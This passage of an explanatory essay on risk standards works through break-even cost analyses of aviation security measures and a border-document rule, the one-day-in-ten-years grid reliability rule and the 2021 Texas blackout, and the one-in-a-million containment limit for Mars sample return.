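Each extra measure can stop only some of that 6.6%. A barrier that stops three-quarters of it removes about 5% of the original risk. Marshals are assumed to defeat hijackers almost every time they are on the same flight, but to have only a 10% chance of being on it, so they remove about 0.7%. That 10% is generous, since outside estimates put marshals on fewer than 5% of flights.

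A barrier costs about $30,000, so fitting 6,000 aircraft would cost $180 million. Stewart and Mueller rounded this up to $200 million and spread it over 20 years at 3% interest, which gives $13.5 million a year. The marshals cost about $1.2 billion a year, of which $250 million is income the airlines lose on the seats the marshals occupy.

For the loss, they started with the 2001 attacks, which cost up to $200 billion, including the damage to the economy. Two of the four aircraft did most of the harm, so they took $100 billion as the upper limit for one aircraft. The attack on the Pentagon, at about $10 billion, gave a lower limit, and they used $50 billion as a reasonable average. The break-even rates are then:

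- Barriers: $13.5 million ÷ ($50 billion × 5%) = 0.0054, or one attack every 185 years
- Armed pilots: $22 million ÷ ($50 billion × 2%) = 0.022, or one every 45 years
- Air marshals: $1.2 billion ÷ ($50 billion × 1%) = 2.4 attacks every year

The 1% figure for the marshals' share of the risk is rounded up from the paper's more exact estimate of 0.6%. At 0.6%, there would have to be four attacks a year to justify the marshals' cost.

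Marshals do so badly partly because cheaper measures remove most of the same risk. Stewart and Mueller considered a package that put barriers on every aircraft, doubled funding for armed pilots and cut funding for marshals by three-quarters. It would remove 5.8% of the risk for about $358 million a year. Restoring the marshals' full budget would raise the reduction to 5.9% and cost another $900 million. By the break-even formula, that extra spending would be justified only if there were at least 18 attacks a year.

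### Comparing the answer with the record

Stewart and Mueller note in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (2018) that terrorists had made no attempts on airliners in the United States since the 2001 attacks. The rule of three from software testing gives a rough upper bound on the rate of attempts. Sixteen years without one, from 2002 to 2017, put the 95% upper bound at 3 ÷ 16 a year, or about one attempt every five years. This is far below the 2.4 attacks a year needed to justify the cost of marshals. But it is also about 35 times higher than the rate at which barriers break even, so we can't conclude from the record that barriers are worth their cost. The case for barriers is that they are cheap enough to be worth buying even if attacks are very rare.

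This comparison assumes that there would be about as many attempts without existing security as there are with it. If security deters many attackers, the true value of p is higher.

The US has since started to require barriers, but slowly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers* (2023) implements a 2018 law. Its deadline for new aircraft was August 2025, but the FAA delayed it by a year after airlines asked for more time to train crews, according to FlightGlobal's *Horizon Air seeks more time to comply with cockpit barrier rule* (2026). Most of the exemptions ended on 31 July 2026, Infobae's *La segunda barrera que nació del 11-S* (2026) reports, but the rule doesn't cover the thousands of aircraft already flying. Congress has told the FAA to extend the rule to those aircraft, which the Congressional Research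 Service (2024) expected to take roughly four and a half years. Stewart and Mueller's figures, however, assume that every aircraft has a barrier.

### How the assumed loss and risk aversion change the answer

The break-even probability is inversely proportional to the loss, so doubling the loss halves the attack rate needed to justify a measure. The table keeps the shares of risk removed at 5%, 2% and 1%.

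| Loss from one attack | Barriers | Armed pilots | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | one attack every 37 years | one every 9 years | 12 a year |
| $50 billion | one every 185 years | one every 45 years | 2.4 a year |
| $100 billion | one every 370 years | one every 91 years | 1.2 a year |
| $200 billion | one every 740 years | one every 182 years | 3 every 5 years |

The ranking of the three measures stays the same throughout. Even if one hijacked aircraft did as much damage as all four did in 2001, air marshals would justify their cost only if attacks were to occur more often than once every two years.

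These are single estimates, and the inputs are uncertain. A companion paper, *Aviation Security, Risk Assessment, and Risk Aversion for Public Decisionmaking* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013), gives the losses and the effectiveness of each layer a range of possible values and draws from these ranges many times. In its results, there would have to be 2.6 attacks a year for marshals to have a 90% chance of being worth their cost. Barriers had a better than 90% chance even if the probability of an attack was 6% a year, or one attack every 17 years. That rate is higher than one in 185 years because it is based on 90% confidence that barriers are worth their cost, rather than on benefits matching costs on average.

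The analysis so far has assumed a risk-neutral decision-maker, who treats a 1% chance of losing $50 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $500 million. A risk-averse decision-maker would pay more than $500 million to avoid that chance. In the companion paper, a very risk-averse decision-maker had a 48% chance of preferring to keep the marshals even if the probability of an attack was only 1% a year. The paper adds that few, if any, government agencies are that risk-averse. It argues for risk neutrality because a government can absorb losses that would ruin a person or a company, and because money spent on a remote danger could save more lives elsewhere.

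Their 2018 paper allows for moderate risk aversion more simply. British safety regulators expect employers to adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, which commonly means more than three times the benefit and in some circumstances up to ten times. Accepting a cost of three times the benefit divides the marshals' break-even rate by three, to 0.8 attacks a year. A factor of ten lowers it to about one attack every four years, only a little above the upper bound from the record. The case against marshals is therefore strong for a risk-neutral or moderately cautious government, but much weaker for one willing to pay ten times the expected benefit.

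Stewart and Mueller rated a security measure as acceptable if it cost no more than three times its benefit. Sniffer dogs and police and FBI task forces passed only because of this allowance. Stewart and Mueller estimated that, against bombs carried by passengers, each dollar spent on dogs prevented 44 cents of expected losses, and each dollar spent on task forces prevented 69 cents. Each dollar spent on air marshals prevented about two cents of losses, so marshals failed even with the allowance.

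### RAND's study of border documents

The formula can also be solved for a different unknown. In 2007, officials wanted to require a passport or similar document from US citizens returning by land from Canada or Mexico. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a study for RAND, asked how much of the country's total terrorism risk the rule would have to remove. If the expected yearly loss from all terrorism is known, the answer is:

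Required reduction = yearly cost of the rule ÷ expected yearly loss from terrorism

The preferred version of the rule would cost $360 million a year. LaTourrette and Willis estimated the expected loss with an insurance industry model that covers thousands of possible targets, with probabilities based on expert judgement. The estimates ranged from $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending mainly on the dollar value they assigned to a death or an injury. To justify its cost, the rule would therefore have to remove between 7% and 13% of the risk. If the true risk was half as large, the range would be 14% to 26%, and if it was twice as large, the range would be 3.5% to 6.6%.

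The answer depends on the model's estimate of the risk, which in the standard case was an average of 450 workers killed by terrorism in the US each year. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, count 19 Americans killed by Islamist terrorists inside the country in the 12 years after the 2001 attacks. The two figures are compatible because much of the modelled risk comes from rare catastrophes, and 12 years could easily pass without one. But if the true loss was only $500 million a year, the rule would have to remove about 70% of the risk to justify its cost. The model also left out indirect economic losses, government buildings and casualties who were not workers, which makes its estimate of the loss lower than it would otherwise be.

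LaTourrette and Willis also worked out how often the rule would have to prevent one particular type of attack to break even, the approach Stewart and Mueller later used for hijackings. At a slightly higher cost of $425 million a year, it would have to prevent one average nuclear explosion, with a loss of $42 billion, every 100 years. They thought this approach suited measures aimed at one type of attack, such as cockpit barriers, better than border checks, which might affect many types.

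Neither calculation shows whether the document rule would work. Even if officials know that it must remove 7% of the risk, they still need evidence that it can, which LaTourrette and Willis did not have.

### Objections and replies

Marshals may have deterred people from attempting attacks, which no record would show. Stewart and Mueller tried to allow for this by raising the marshals' chance of stopping a hijacking from 10% to 25%. Marshals would then remove 1.7% of the risk and break even at about 1.4 attacks a year. Mueller and Stewart also point out that there were few plots in the months and years just after the 2001 attacks, before the new security was fully in place. They doubt that many large plots have been foiled in secret, since police usually publicise their successes. When a *Washington Post* reporter asked officials for examples of such plots, even in general terms, she received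 none. This is reasonable evidence that there were few capable attackers to deter, but we can't use it to separate the effect of marshals from that of the reinforced doors, which were in place by 2003.

A hijacker who gives up on airliners may bomb a train instead. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists are less adaptable than analysts assume, and that their choice of target is often close to random from the defender's point of view. They also tested the case of attackers who adapt but still try to bomb an aircraft. Help from an airport employee raised an attacker's chance of success from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 9. This answers the concern that a clever attacker could defeat aviation security, but it doesn't show that attackers won't switch to trains. Stewart and Mueller themselves say that the most sensible way for a terrorist to adapt would be to leave airliners alone.

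Displacement reduces the benefit of every measure that protects only aircraft, so it weakens the case for both marshals and barriers. If nine-tenths of the harm that barriers prevent moved elsewhere, barriers would break even at one attack every 18 or 19 years instead of one every 185 years. That is still far less frequent than the rate at which marshals break even.

Stewart and Mueller multiplied the rates for each security layer as if the layers were independent, much as reactor engineers once did with backup generators. But a team skilled enough to avoid the police may also be good at getting weapons through a checkpoint, in which case more hijackers would reach the aircraft and every defence on board would be worth more. Stewart and Mueller admit that independence may not always hold, but found that large changes in the assumed rates didn't alter their conclusions. Even if all 11 layers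 before boarding stopped nobody, marshals would remove only about 2.1% of the risk, and it would still take more than one attack a year to justify their cost.

The $50 billion estimate includes lost tourism and business but not wars, although the 2001 attacks led the US into expensive ones. For marshals to break even at one attack every ten years, each attack would have to cause $1.2 trillion in losses. Only a war or something comparable could plausibly make a single hijacking that expensive. To the argument that security spending is worthwhile if it removes the political pressure for a war, Mueller and Stewart reply that after 2001 the US paid for both the security and the wars. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a measure that prevented an attack would also prevent any war the attack would have led to.

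Some losses have no agreed value. A study for Homeland Security suggested valuing the loss from a death by terrorism at twice that from other deaths. This would change the estimate for air marshals little, because deaths accounted for only about $20 billion of the $200 billion lost in 2001. It matters more for the border rule, where deaths made up between 20% and nearly 70% of the expected loss. Fear is harder to price, but Stewart and Mueller argue that marshals do little to reassure passengers, who rarely know whether one is on board. Security measures also do harm that hasn't been priced, such as reducing privacy.

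## Power grids: a standard that counts blackouts and ignores their size

For decades, electricity planners in North America have aimed to build enough power plants to keep shortages down to about one day in ten years. They use this target whether a shortage leaves one town dark for an hour or most of a state for days. Like the core damage frequency of a reactor, the standard covers how often something goes wrong but not how much harm it does. The break-even calculations for air marshals instead start from a known loss and solve for a probability.

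The rule's origins are obscure, but Stenclik (2024), in *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition*, a report for the non-profit Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), traces it to papers by G. Calabrese, an engineer at the New York utility Consolidated Edison in the 1940s. Calabrese thought one day in about 5.6 years would be satisfactory, or one day in 50 years if operators first lowered the voltage to save power, and he wanted planners to adjust the figure to local conditions. Most of the continent settled on one day in ten years. Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger, whom Stenclik quotes, thought this standard had lasted partly because customers rarely complained.

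### How planners estimate the frequency

The measure behind the rule is loss-of-load expectation, the average number of days a year on which supply falls short of demand (engineers call demand "load"). Planners can't wait decades to observe it, so they simulate it. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Resource Adequacy Background* describes the method. A computer model generates many possible versions of a year, with different plant breakdowns and other conditions in proportion to their estimated probabilities, and compares supply with demand in each one. The planner then counts the shortages:

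Loss-of-load expectation = days with a shortage ÷ simulated years

If 1,000 simulated years contain 100 days with a shortage, the result is 0.1 days a year, or one day in ten years. A day counts in full even if the shortage lasts only 15 minutes.

Suppose a small grid has to supply 800 megawatts (MW) every day from 100 MW plants, each out of service on 5% of days, independently of the others. With ten plants, the grid runs short whenever three or more are out, which happens on 1.15% of days, or 4.2 days a year. An 11th plant cuts this to 0.57 days a year and a 12th to 0.07, so the grid needs 12 plants to meet the standard.

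Now suppose that once in 50 years a cold spell stops half of those 12 plants for four days. That adds 4 ÷ 50 = 0.08 days a year, and the grid no longer meets the standard. Stenclik says that current models still tend to treat weather as independent of other problems, so they treat a shortage as several plants breaking down by chance when demand is high. Reactor engineers made a similar mistake when they assumed that backup generators would fail independently.

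### Two grids with one blackout a decade

Even a perfect simulation would leave out the size of each shortage. Two grids could each have one blackout every ten years, with 1,000 MW of demand unmet for 2 hours in one and 20,000 MW unmet for 70 hours in the other.

Planners can compare them by expected unserved energy, the average electricity demand that goes unmet each year. The first grid loses 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a decade, or 200 MWh a year. The second loses 20,000 × 70 = 1.4 million MWh a decade, or 140,000 MWh a year.

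| Yearly average | First grid | Second grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Days with a shortage | 0.1 | 0.3 or 0.4 | 3 or 4 |
| Hours of shortage | 0.2 | 7 | 35 |
| Expected unserved energy | 200 MWh | 140,000 MWh | 700 |

Counting days instead of events reflects a blackout's size only slightly better, because a 70-hour blackout counts as three or four days. Many European countries count hours, with limits such as three hours a year in France and Britain. This measures how long a blackout lasts but not how much of the grid is off.

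Planners could once ignore the difference because most shortages were alike, so the number of days with a shortage was a fair guide to the unserved energy. This is becoming less true because batteries can cover a few hours on a summer evening but not a week of winter cold, which leaves fewer but larger shortages. In one simulation by PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern US, 67% of the days with a shortage were in summer, but 68% of the unserved energy was in winter. A planner who counted only days might therefore buy equipment that helps mainly in summer.

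### Texas, February 2021

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, power plants in Texas were failing in large numbers as an arctic front moved through the state. When demand exceeds supply, a grid's frequency drops, and if it stays too low, plants disconnect themselves and make the shortage worse. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had to cut off customers to prevent this. The federal energy regulator (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that sets and enforces reliability standards, examined the blackout in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). At one point, operators had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of plants from disconnecting, a loss that could have blacked out the whole grid.

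ERCOT cut power to customers for nearly three days, and the cuts peaked at 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some of them for four days. An average of 34,000 MW of Texas's generating capacity was out of action for over two days, and the state could import little more than 1,000 MW from its neighbours. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the state's economy lost $80 billion to $130 billion.

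The storm killed 246 people, according to the state's final count (The Texas Tribune, 2022). Insurance Journal (2022) reports that 161 people died of cold and 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning. Another 22 died because of dangerous roads, so the blackout did not cause all of the deaths.

The plants' failures were linked. Freezing equipment caused 44% of the outages across Texas and neighbouring states. Another 31% came from fuel problems, mainly a shortage of natural gas, and the blackout itself cut power to some of the gas facilities that supplied the plants. FERC and NERC had repeatedly urged owners to protect their plants against winter weather, but 81% of the outages from freezing happened at temperatures warmer than the minimum the owners said their plants could handle.

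Texas had the fewest events of the three recent American blackouts that Stenclik compares. It had one, while California had two in August 2020 and the Southeast had two in December 2022. But Texas lost 990,000 MWh, about 25 times as much as the Southeast and 370 times as much as California.

A grid could have such disasters regularly and still meet the old standard. The Texas blackout spanned four days. If one like it happened every 50 years, with no other shortages in between, the loss-of-load expectation would be 4 ÷ 50 = 0.08 days a year, which is within the limit of 0.1.

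### The standard that followed

After the blackout, the Texas legislature told the state's utility commission to set new reliability requirements, and the commission adopted them in September 2024. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* has three parts:

- **Frequency:** on average, no more than one blackout from a supply shortage in ten years.
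- **Duration:** less than 12 hours.
- **Magnitude:** less than the amount of demand that operators can safely cut off in rotation.

The limit on magnitude exists because operators try to share a blackout among neighbourhoods by switching them off in turn. In 2021 they had to cut so much power that they struggled to rotate the outages, which left some people without electricity for days.

The limits on duration and magnitude each have a tolerance of 1%, so up to 1 in 100 simulated years may contain a blackout that exceeds that limit. A 71-hour blackout every 50 years passes the old test but would break the duration limit, while one every 150 years would still be allowed. The standard also treats a 13-hour blackout and a 71-hour one alike, since both are over the limit. ERCOT has to report expected unserved energy, but the standard doesn't cap it.

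If the grid fails the test, ERCOT must propose changes to the electricity market and estimate their cost, and the commission then decides whether any are necessary. ERCOT (2026) expected the first assessment, which covers 2026 and 2029, to take all of 2026. In August, officials said that a pause on connecting new data centres could affect the assessment (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

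### Measuring the worst years

The Texas limit on duration is an example of value at risk. To calculate this measure, a planner records the longest blackout in each simulated year, using zero for years that have none. The 99% value at risk is the length that only the worst 1% of years exceed. The planner can do the same for the power or energy lost. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which plans for the northwestern US, has proposed limits at 97.5%, meaning that a grid may exceed them once in 40 years. The proposed limits are 8 hours and 1,200 MW for blackouts, and 9,600 MWh for the energy lost in a year.

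Value at risk doesn't depend on how bad the worst years are. Conditional value at risk does, because it is the average of the cases beyond the cut-off. Suppose a planner simulates 1,000 years for each of two grids. In both grids, 990 years have no blackout longer than 11 hours, and at least one has a blackout of exactly that length. In the ten worst years, the blackouts last 13 hours on the first grid and 70 hours on the second:

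- 99% value at risk: 11 hours for both grids
- 99% conditional value at risk: 13 hours for the first grid and 70 hours for the second

Expected unserved energy includes the size of every blackout, but like any expected loss, it is an average. One blackout of 2,000 MWh every ten years averages 200 MWh a year, and so does one of 1.4 million MWh every 7,000 years.

Stenclik therefore argues for using several measures at once. At a minimum, planners would use loss-of-load expectation, expected unserved energy and a measure of the worst cases, and would explain why the chosen level of reliability is worth its cost. In an informal poll of about 175 specialists and other interested people, 75% preferred a combination of measures. Most respondents were attending events on this subject, so the poll may overstate support in the wider industry.

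All of these measures need good estimates of how often extreme weather happens, but the estimates for the worst years depend on very little data. In a study of a future Texas grid with more renewable power, nearly half of the simulated shortages came from just three days in 40 years of weather records. Its estimate of the risk is too high if those three days were unusually bad luck, or too low if the next 40 years bring worse days.

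### Stress tests

Stenclik recommends stress tests for events too rare to give a reliable probability. Planners choose a severe event, such as a long cold spell with little gas, and check whether the grid could get through it. Tri-State, a power supplier that plans this way in Colorado, requires that no extreme weather event cause more than three hours of shortage or leave more than 20% of demand unmet in any hour. A grid that fails the test may need new investment even if it meets the one-in-ten rule.

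A stress test can also show which kind of investment would help. Another gas plant in Texas may achieve little if it would freeze in the same storm as the others. Winter protection or a power line to a region with different weather could be more useful, but planners may overlook these options if they only ask how much capacity to add.

Stress tests are a form of worst-case design, so planners still have to choose the worst case. Stenclik advises them to pick events that are rare but credible and to avoid implausible doomsday scenarios, which would make protection too expensive. Without a probability, deciding what is "credible" is a matter of judgement, as it was for dams and reactors. This is a good reason to use stress tests alongside the simulations rather than instead of them.

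### What NERC measures now

NERC already uses measures of both time and energy to assess North America's grids. In its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), an area is at high risk if its expected shortages exceed 2.4 hours a year, if its expected unmet demand exceeds 20 parts per million (0.002%) of yearly demand, or if it misses its own regulator's target. Risk is "elevated" starting at 0.1 hours of shortage a year or 2 parts per million of unmet demand.

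NERC's Mark Olson told Power Magazine that the high-risk criteria generally align with the one-in-ten rule. The match is loose, because a limit of 2.4 hours a year allows 24 hours of shortage in ten years, while under the usual one-in-ten rule a single two-hour shortage uses up the decade's allowance.

The assessment found that 13 of 23 areas face elevated or high risk within five years, mainly because demand from data centres is growing faster than supply. These are some of its projections for 2029:

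| Area | Hours of shortage | Unmet demand (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| PJM (eastern US) | 10.0 | 65.5 |
| MISO (central US) | 6.6 | 42.4 |
| Northwestern US | 85.0 | 36.6 |
| Texas | 3.6 | 18.8 |

The two measures can give different results. The Northwest would be short of power for about 13 times as many hours as MISO, but MISO would lose a larger share of its energy. Texas is over the limit for hours but just under the limit for energy.

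These projections may be too pessimistic. Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) find a lower risk when they count generation, imports and demand more completely in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, written for environmental groups. NERC says that it left out most of the plants in new fast-track programmes, and that those planned in MISO would eliminate MISO's projected reserve shortfall. Its outlook for the summer of 2026 was also better, with three regions at elevated risk, down from six the year before. However, The National Law Review's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card. But Read the Fine Print* (2026) quotes a NERC director warning that overall risk was not declining.

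In the days after a storm called Fern struck in January 2026, grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level, but never had to cut customers off, according to NERC's chief executive (Robb, 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*). About a million people still lost power because ice brought down local lines. None of this counts under the one-in-ten rule, which covers only shortages of supply. A later review by FERC and NERC credited better winter preparation, among other things. But Robb said the winter had brought the system "close to the edge", as quoted in T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements* (2026).

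### The case for the old rule

The one-in-ten rule has advantages. It gives planners a single number that they can easily convert into an amount of capacity to buy. Most of North America uses the same limit, so regulators can compare regions. "One day in ten years" is also easier to understand than 0.002% of demand, and people care about frequency itself. Stenclik notes that voters may be angrier about frequent small blackouts than about a rare large one, even if the large one does more economic damage.

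A fixed limit is also hard to manipulate in one respect, because nobody has to estimate the cost of a blackout to apply it. If the standard depended on that cost, companies that sell power plants would have a reason to argue for a high figure and large customers for a low one.

Batteries have made the rule easier to game, though. In a study of a future Texas grid, analysts changed only how the model used the batteries during a shortage. The loss-of-load expectation was 0.08 days a year when the batteries discharged as soon as the shortage began, and 0.11 when they spread their energy out to make the shortage shallower. The same grid therefore passes or fails depending on a setting in the model. Expected unserved energy was 725 MWh a year in both cases, because the batteries held the same amount of energy.

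### Putting a price on lost power

To decide how much reliability is worth paying for, planners need the value of lost load, which is the cost to customers of each MWh they don't receive. European countries use it to set their limits. One extra MW of capacity saves one MWh in every hour of shortage, so it pays for itself if there are enough such hours:

Acceptable hours of shortage = yearly cost of 1 MW of capacity ÷ value of lost load

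This is the same reasoning as the break-even probability in aviation security. In British government figures from 2013, the central estimate for the cost of capacity works out at about £47,300 per MW a year. If lost load costs £17,000 per MWh, the acceptable shortage is 2.8 hours a year. At £35,500 it is 1.3 hours, and at £10,300 it is 4.6 hours.

The formula also gives the cost of lost load that the one-in-ten rule implies. At the British cost of capacity, one two-hour shortage a decade is the right amount only if lost load costs about £237,000 per MWh, while one 70-hour blackout a decade is right only if it costs about £6,800 per MWh. Both meet the rule, so the implied cost per MWh is 35 times lower for the far worse blackout.

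The cost assigned to each lost MWh should be higher for longer blackouts, because damage grows faster than the length of a blackout. The cost also depends on the season and the customer, and Stenclik warns that a single figure can hide unequal effects on richer and poorer households. Texas uses $35,000 per MWh, based on a survey of customers. At that rate, the 990,000 MWh lost in 2021 would have cost about $35 billion, less than half of the Dallas economists' lowest estimate.

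## Samples from Mars: a probability limit for a harm nobody can estimate

Grid planners could estimate the size of a blackout but leave it out of the one-in-ten rule, whereas nobody can estimate the harm that material from Mars might do on Earth. A leak would probably be harmless if the material contained nothing alive, but a living organism might spread, and nobody could then remove it. Engineers can calculate the chance that a container leaks, however, and space agencies have based their main numerical limit on that. The chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle should be no more than one in a million.

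### Planetary protection rules

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" caused by matter from space. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, has turned this duty into a detailed policy, which COSPAR (2024) describes as not legally binding. Spacecraft need no special precautions when returning from places that scientists believe to be lifeless. COSPAR (2021) puts returns from all other places in a stricter category called restricted Earth return, which automatically includes Mars.

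The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), a report for the European Space Agency (ESA), lists the requirements for this category. A mission must "break the chain of contact" with Mars, which means no hardware exposed to Martian material, even indirectly, may return to Earth uncontained. The samples must stay sealed until they reach a secure laboratory. Scientists must test them for life and biological hazards, or sterilise them, before any part may leave.

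NASA's planetary protection officer drafted the numerical limit in June 1999 for an earlier mission, according to *A Reliable Earth Return System for Safe Recovery of Mars Samples* (Braun, Killough and colleagues, 2000). *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) quotes the current European version in full. It applies to any unsterilised particle at least 0.01 micrometres across (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre) and covers the first 100 years after the samples leave Mars.

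If a returning capsule caused damage, a UN convention would make the country that launched it liable without limit, whereas Congress capped the liability of American reactor owners. The European Science Foundation was much less certain that the convention would cover a leak from a laboratory.

### How small a particle counts

The original limit applied to particles of 0.2 µm or more. A workshop had put the smallest possible free-living cell at about that size, but biologists then found smaller ones. Some bacteria from 120,000-year-old Greenland ice passed through a 0.1 µm filter and still grew.

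The European Science Foundation also considered viruses and gene transfer agents, both of which are smaller than cells. Gene transfer agents are virus-like particles that carry genes from one microbe to another. If Mars has Earth-like life, it probably has viruses too. A virus needs a suitable host cell, so the risk from a Martian one seemed "almost negligible", but nobody could show that it was zero.

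| | Diameter |
|---|---|
| Original limit | 0.2 µm |
| Smallest free-living microbes observed | 0.12–0.2 µm |
| Gene transfer agents | 0.03–0.08 µm |
| Smallest virus observed | 0.017 µm |
| Limit recommended in 2012 | 0.01 µm |

Under the 2012 report, independent experts may accept the release of a single particle of up to 0.05 µm if engineers cannot meet the 0.01 µm limit at reasonable cost. The report calls the release of anything larger unacceptable under any circumstances. Engineers cannot guarantee that no larger particle will escape, so in practice the one-in-a-million limit has to cover those particles as well.

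### Why one in a million?

The European Science Foundation kept the probability limit at one in a million mainly because regulators elsewhere use the same figure. Its report traced the figure to American food regulation in the 1970s, when officials treated a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer as "essentially zero". The figure then spread to drinking water, chemicals and industrial plants, although the report said it was "almost impossible to find a justification for it".

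A one-in-a-million limit also means different things in different places. The American food standard limits the risk of cancer over a lifetime, while a British safety guideline limits the risk of death in a single year, which adds up to about 70 in a million over 70 years. Both limits apply to each person separately. If 100 million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, about 100 of them will get it. If the chance of releasing a Martian organism is one in a million, almost certainly nobody will be harmed, but in the worst case a release could harm everybody at once.

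The report found closer parallels in standards that limit the probability of an event without stating its consequences, such as the one-in-a-million limit on the chance that a surgical instrument still carries a live microbe after sterilisation. American health officials call that standard "strictly arbitrary". For the Mars limit, NASA wanted to start from a figure that the public already accepted and that was strict enough to reveal design and cost problems early.

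A European review in 2025 kept both the probability limit and the particle size. Stoll reports that it called one in a million "a practical convention" and warned that recent pandemics may have changed what risks people will accept.

### Dividing the limit into a budget

Engineers can't design a seal to meet a limit that covers a whole mission, so they divide the limit into a probability budget, which gives each possible cause of a release its own share. Aviation regulators arrived at their billion-hour target in the same way. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems, so the regulators allowed one system-related accident per ten million hours. They assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each one a hundredth of the total, or one per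 billion hours.

The most developed plan to bring samples back from Mars was a NASA-ESA mission, since cancelled, to fetch those collected by the Perseverance rover. *The Planetary Protection Strategy of Mars Sample Return's Earth Return Orbiter Mission* (Cataldo, Affentranger and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. A rocket would carry the sample container into orbit around Mars, where a second spacecraft would catch it, sterilise the outside with ultraviolet light and seal it inside another vessel. Near Earth, the spacecraft would release the samples in a capsule and steer away. The capsule would have no parachute that could fail, and would hit soft ground in Utah at about 145 km/h.

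A budget for such a mission might look like this, with invented numbers:

| How material could escape | Allowance (chances in a million) |
|---|---|
| Live material remains on the outside of the container | 0.1 |
| The seals leak | 0.1 |
| The capsule breaks up during re-entry | 0.3 |
| The container breaks on landing | 0.3 |
| The spacecraft fails to steer away and hits Earth | 0.1 |
| Other causes | 0.1 |
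| **Total** | **1.0** |

Each allowance becomes a target for the designers. Suppose the capsule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the soft ground, and the samples can escape only if it does. To keep the chance of escape within 0.3 in a million, the two vessels around the samples can both fail in no more than 3 in 10,000 such crashes, because 0.001 × 0.0003 is 0.3 in a million. If the vessels fail independently, each can fail in up to 1.7% of crashes. But a crash hard enough to break one could well break the other. If a tenth of each vessel's failures have a cause that breaks both, each can fail in only about 0.3% of crashes, roughly a sixth of the rate allowed when they fail independently.

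Nobody can check the total by testing complete missions, since the rule of three would require three million failure-free returns. Engineers instead combine tests of the parts with models. Braun and colleagues found that heat protection, stability, impact and recovery were the main sources of risk in an early design, and that a single full-scale test flight could address more than half of the total risk. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification and Reliability Assessment for Mars Sample Return* (2024) describes a statistical model of the capsule under stress, whose results indicated that the one-in-a-million goal was feasible.

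The engineers who planned the mission did not want to rely on probabilities alone. NASA's technical standard accepts a release probability below one in a million for each phase of a mission but doesn't require it. Five phases that each just met the figure would add up to five in a million, which is looser than the European limit. Clement (2025), in *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance*, explains that the American team doubted it could apply a probabilistic standard with high certainty in every phase. It planned to use one of three tests for each part of the system:

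- Where analysis was enough, as with stray dust, the calculated chance of a release would be far below the limit, for example 1 in 100 million.
- Where engineers could build a physical barrier, it would have to survive selected extreme landings, including some with a probability of only about one in a million.
- Where weight or the environment made both impossible, the team would use the best available technology.

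The second test is a form of worst-case design, as used for dams, except that the engineers also estimate roughly how likely the worst case is. ESA also required that its spacecraft still be able to release the capsule and steer away from Earth even after any two independent failures or operator errors.

### What the limit can and cannot mean

A limit on releases covers the probability in an expected loss but not the consequences. The European Science Foundation describes the limit as a "reduction factor". However dangerous the samples are, a mission that meets the limit carries at most a millionth of the risk of releasing them deliberately. But the report stresses that this is not the same as an acceptable risk, because a millionth of an unknown quantity is still unknown. A few invented cases show how wide the range is:

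- Nothing in the samples can do harm: no expected deaths
- A release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people: 0.000001 × 0.0001 × 1 million = 0.0001 expected deaths
- A release has a 1 in 10 chance of killing a billion people: 0.000001 × 0.1 × 1 billion = 100 expected deaths

All three missions meet the limit. In the second case, 10,000 such missions would cause one death on average. In the third, few people would think the science worth the risk.

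The limit also can't show whether more protection would be worth its cost. Suppose engineers could reduce the chance of a release from one in a million to one in ten million for $500 million. By the break-even reasoning used for air marshals, this would be worthwhile only if the average damage from a release exceeded $500 million ÷ 0.0000009, or about $560 trillion. If each life is worth $10 million, a release would need about a 0.7% chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. Most experts would put the chance far lower, but they have no data to convince someone who disagrees.

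The limit does set a level of effort, so designers know when they have done enough and reviewers can check their work. That effort may not go where the danger is greatest, though. The European Science Foundation thought a release was most likely to come from human error or a deliberate act after the samples reach the laboratory, but its study group had no mandate to consider human factors. If the laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak over its lifetime, the flight would account for only about 1% of the total chance of a release.

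### The precautionary argument

A Martian organism could do serious damage only if it escaped, survived, multiplied, spread and then caused disease or displaced species on Earth. Researchers can model an outbreak of a known disease from its incubation period, infectiousness and death rate, but they have none of these figures for an organism that may not exist.

There are good reasons to expect no harm. Germs that infect people have usually evolved alongside people or other animals, and Mars has had neither. They must also grow at 37°C, while Mars rarely gets warmer than 20°C. Perseverance takes its samples from the top few centimetres of the ground, where radiation would kill any exposed cell of a kind known on Earth. But dormant life is harder to rule out, and small releases on Earth have sometimes had enormous effects. In 1952 someone released the myxoma virus on one French estate, and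 within two years it had killed 90% of the country's wild rabbits.

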